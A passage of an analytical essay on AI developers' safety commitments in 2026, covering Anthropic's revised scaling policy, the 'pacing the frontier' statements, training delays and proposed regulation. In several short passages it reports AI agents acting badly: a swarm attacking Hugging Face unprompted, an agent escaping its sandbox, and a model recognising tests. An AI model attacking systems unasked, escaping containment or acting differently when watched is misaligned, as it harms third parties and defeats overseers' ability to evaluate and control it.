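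Critics also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. This shows that revision was difficult inside Anthropic, but it would not satisfy outsiders who had relied on the policy, since they had no say in whether to release the company from it.

The damage to trust also affects the new policy, because Anthropic's commitments about competitors can reassure a rival only if the rival believes Anthropic would honour them. Like the captains in the first bay, developers need to trust each other, and they will find it harder to trust a company that has just withdrawn a commitment.

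### Targets a company can reach

Besides citing competition, Karnofsky supports the revision because he thinks public targets change what a company does when they are ambitious but achievable. His best example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The old policy required strong protection against jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. That requirement got many departments to cooperate on programs that block dangerous requests, and he believes they would not have achieved as much without it.

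The undefined higher levels had a worse effect, because they gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models had not crossed the threshold. People at Anthropic expected these levels to require protection that the company could not realistically provide in time, so a model that crossed the threshold might have forced a pause. Williams and Freund agree that this was a perverse incentive. A company may well describe its model's dangers more honestly if admitting them doesn't force it to shut down.

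This is good evidence about which targets work, but it doesn't show that a company owes the public only what it can achieve without slowing down. Mowshowitz objects in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep people safe, so a developer that does less is by definition not doing enough. Anthropic can answer that its own plan is only meant to be its contribution. But Karnofsky sets that contribution partly by what the company can achieve at its present speed, which is one of the things his critics want it to change.

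### Who creates political will

Anthropic blames part of its difficulty on an "anti-regulatory political climate". Critics reply that developers help create that climate. One of them wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say loudly that a pause is both possible and desirable, instead of treating political will as beyond the company's influence. Williams and Freund argue more moderately that if the problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own logic it should push harder for regulation, and they thought its efforts lagged. They also worry that other companies will cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

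A lone pause might create political will, because few things would show more clearly that a company believed its own warnings. Williams and Freund think it could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the political environment of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He adds that the company leading a race can most credibly propose a draw, so one that has dropped out may have less influence. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not want to commit to one because he cannot specify those circumstances in advance.

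Neither side had much evidence, because no leading developer had tried pausing alone. Karnofsky's argument against such a pause is strongest when the company cannot explain its decision, the test results are ambiguous and nobody else is alarmed. It is weaker if the company could publish clear evidence of danger when it pauses.

He also thought that regulation requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses had not come close to passing. One critic pointed out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has developers go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Karnofsky agrees with his critics that society cannot leave the matter to the companies, and he thinks regulators should know that the companies are not planning to restrain themselves. That warning is useful if it leads to a law, but if rivals hear only that even the most safety-minded developer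 will not stop, it may confirm their reasons for racing, as the harbour master's announcement did.

### The duties Anthropic accepts instead

A debtor who cannot pay on time still has to tell her creditor and do what she can. Anthropic accepts some comparable duties. It commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead partly because others would create the risk anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the Risk Report, and the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors'.

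Anthropic has done some of this. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which Anthropic compared with the results of its public bounty programme. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, which Williams and Freund see as the weakness of the whole arrangement.

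Outside reviewers can correct for that if they see enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check conclusions like these. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, but it means competition limits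 the duty to disclose as well as the duty to pause.

The duty to press for regulation is the least definite. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" its industry recommendations, partly through policy advocacy, and Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But the policy sets no minimum for this advocacy. When Anthropic judges that the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what others are doing, it must report the steps it took to warn the public and encourage regulation, but it could comply by truthfully reporting that it had done very little. The policy's second version had promised a significant investment in persuading the US government in similar situations.

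## What changed when AI developers called for a slowdown

In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not commit to the strictest safeguards unless its rivals adopted them too. By the end of November it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rival had agreed to wait. In between, employees, rival executives and members of Congress all publicly called for more caution. If their pressure made the delay possible, it expanded what developers can do, as an announcement to both captains would in the first bay. But Anthropic may have been able to delay all along and not chosen to until then.

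### From a staff petition to a training delay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing the most advanced AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

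The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. A researcher who privately wanted a slower race could now see that senior people at rival companies wanted at least the option of one. But nobody learned that a rival would wait, which is what the captains needed to know. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, which gave anyone who believed him a reason not to go first.

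On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

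Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company with the kind of access employees have, but did not commit it to slowing down alone. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some coordination is legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

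*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman added a commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

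OpenAI also held back some of its own work. After finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice. It then released Astra, although testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

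Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that a Chinese newspaper, the Global Times, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI. On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all of these checks on its behavior without slowing down.

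On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety-related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

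Amodei thought only a law could make every company comply. He proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a much more powerful model could help improve its successors. The law would also block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that without shared limits, cautious companies would be at a disadvantage. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance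 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Why the companies moved

If developers had been racing mainly because each expected the others to race, we would expect them to match each other's concessions once they heard their rivals endorse a slower pace, and to withdraw their own if nobody reciprocated. Altman's promise about evaluators, made within hours of Amodei's, fits this well.

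The training delay fits this explanation less well, because Anthropic did not make it conditional on anyone else. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report hostile to Amodei. If the summer's statements had made the companies trust each other more, the effect was still small.

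Security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses much better. OpenAI stopped once after finding out how well Astra could hack and again after an agent escaped. A company can have good reason to stop in such cases, whatever it expects its rivals to do. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused Anthropic's delay. But he had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and postponing a training run to improve security and alignment is one way to do that.

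Staff pressure may have affected the timing. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his post, which had 172 million views by then. Amodei published his first essay four days after Coxon resigned, but he had signed the employees' statement in July, so he was not simply giving in to his staff. Altman also said pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, which suggests the discussion began before Coxon's resignation.

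Employees can also change how much caution disadvantages a company. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that rivals become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have done this. In February Karnofsky had feared that if one company paused alone, its rivals would find it easier to recruit. If more than a thousand researchers want a way to slow down, a pause might now attract some of them instead. This is conjecture, and Amodei has an interest in his account of recruitment being true.

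Companies that expected a law would have had less to lose by adopting part of it early, and they might have gained some influence over the rest. Berkowitz reports that in September, 51 days before the midterm elections, legislators were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. By the time of Amodei's second essay, power in Washington was about to shift. Anthropic's 14-day wait also looks like a trial of the longer one Amodei wants Congress to require.

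Still, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO had asked for mandatory testing in June, before the employees' statement appeared. The prospect of a law may therefore explain the timing and detail of his November proposals, but it does not explain why he wanted regulation in the first place.

If the delay was mainly advertising, we would expect it to be well publicised, be hard to check and do little harm to Anthropic's business. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post, finds some evidence of each. Anthropic released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, and announced the delay in Amodei's essay eleven days after trading began. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does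 not show that investors welcomed the delay, because a widely followed stock index added the company the same day and index funds had to buy its shares.

However, Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. As Tech Trenches accepts, false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Commercial interest may have influenced how the company presented the delay without being the reason for it.

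January will be a better test of these explanations. If Anthropic extends the delay while Google keeps releasing models, its restraint cannot depend much on Google's. If it resumes as soon as a rival pulls ahead, trust between developers will look more important than it does now.

### What six weeks can prove

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was able to postpone a training run without its rivals' agreement. Luck doesn't seem to explain it, since the company only had to decide to wait. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model, from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. So Anthropic was already restraining itself alone, at least over a release, in the month when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

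On Estlund's account of ability, the pressure probably did not give Anthropic a new power. It may have made the company more willing to use a power it already had, or reduced the disadvantages of using it. Developers can adopt joint limits, however, only if several of them agree, and public endorsements could help them find out who would.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. They never saw the original November date, and Amodei admits that smaller research projects, which continued, will make up some of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside would probably expose a sham. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on an employee who knows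 the schedule and is willing to lose their job.

A longer delay could put a company much further behind for each week it lasts. 80,000 Hours explains that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, it might make several months' progress in that time and keep getting faster. If it worked three times as fast as researchers do now, it would make as much progress during a six-week pause as they now make in 18 weeks. So a company that can pause for six weeks now without falling too far behind may not be able to do so next year, let alone pause for six months.

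Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which assumes it can stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would not, his objection to pausing has little to do with feasibility.

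It is also unclear whether one developer waiting alone would make the world safer. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, imagines that developing AI quickly has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60%, or 70%. If a delay raises Anthropic's chance of success to 85% but lowers its chance of being first to 40%, the overall chance is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60%, which is still 70%. If its chance of being first fell only to 45%, the delay would help slightly. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and critics dispute Anthropic's confidence that it is the safer developer.

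### Capture, outsiders and enforcement

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules of their industry to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of attempting it. On 12 September 2026 he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". The autumn's pauses partly meet his challenge, but they don't rule out regulatory capture, because a company can make a real sacrifice and still want a law that hurts its competitors more.

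Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues more specifically that only companies with large legal teams could comply with the rules, so the incumbents would write them and shut everyone else out. Amodei could reply that rules for frontier models would not affect most small companies. But they would affect companies trying to catch up with the leaders, which are the competitors an incumbent has most reason to fear.

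The content of Amodei's proposal is better evidence about his motives. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause. An incumbent seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic's lobbying is less reassuring. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while people are debating AI regulation in public and are wary of the industry. However, the leak shows that some of the drafting was private.

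In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough. Even someone who distrusts both Amodei and Sacks could therefore support a law, as long as Anthropic does not write it.

A law in the United States would still not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, China will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back releases for six more months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change.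 Limits on computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, though it rests on rough estimates. It also assumes that all the leading American companies slow down. If only Anthropic waited, Chinese developers could keep learning from OpenAI and Google. Holding back releases also would not stop capabilities from growing inside the companies, so it might preserve the American lead without giving safety researchers much more time.

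Enforcement is the weakest part of the companies' commitments so far. Mowshowitz says embedded evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a company could easily game them. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

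Amodei's proposals would give an agency the power to block dangerous models, which neither the accord nor OpenAI's post provides. But a regulator would need tests that it could trust. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. A cap on computing power would not depend on such tests, but developers would find ways to do more with the same amount.

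### What each party can now do

In February Anthropic could argue that committing to delay alone was unrealistic, but that is harder to argue about another delay of a few weeks. Critics can reasonably ask Anthropic to publish the security and alignment standard that its next model must meet before training starts, and to let an embedded evaluator confirm that the standard has been met. They can also ask for a public record of each 14-day wait, including any safety work the company exempts.

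OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. OpenAI should therefore be able to say what its first limit is and whether it would stop there if a rival did not. Its 2025 clause lets it relax safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model without them, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. In February the clause looked much like Anthropic's policy, but now people can ask OpenAI to narrow or withdraw it.

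AI companies could each take steps that don't require them to trust their rivals very much. Google DeepMind has endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan without saying which parts it would adopt. It could match the promise on evaluators and adopt a 14-day wait, which would use up little of any lead it has. Musk could follow his own suggestion and withhold dangerous capabilities from release. Meta, whose head signed the White House accord, could name its external auditor.

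The US government has powers that the companies lack. Amodei says that some agreements between developers would be legally difficult, so the government could specify which safety agreements they may make. Congress could make the voluntary wait compulsory and fund an agency to check compliance. In February, legislators could have dismissed such a rule as one the industry would never accept, but the head of a leading developer has now asked for it.
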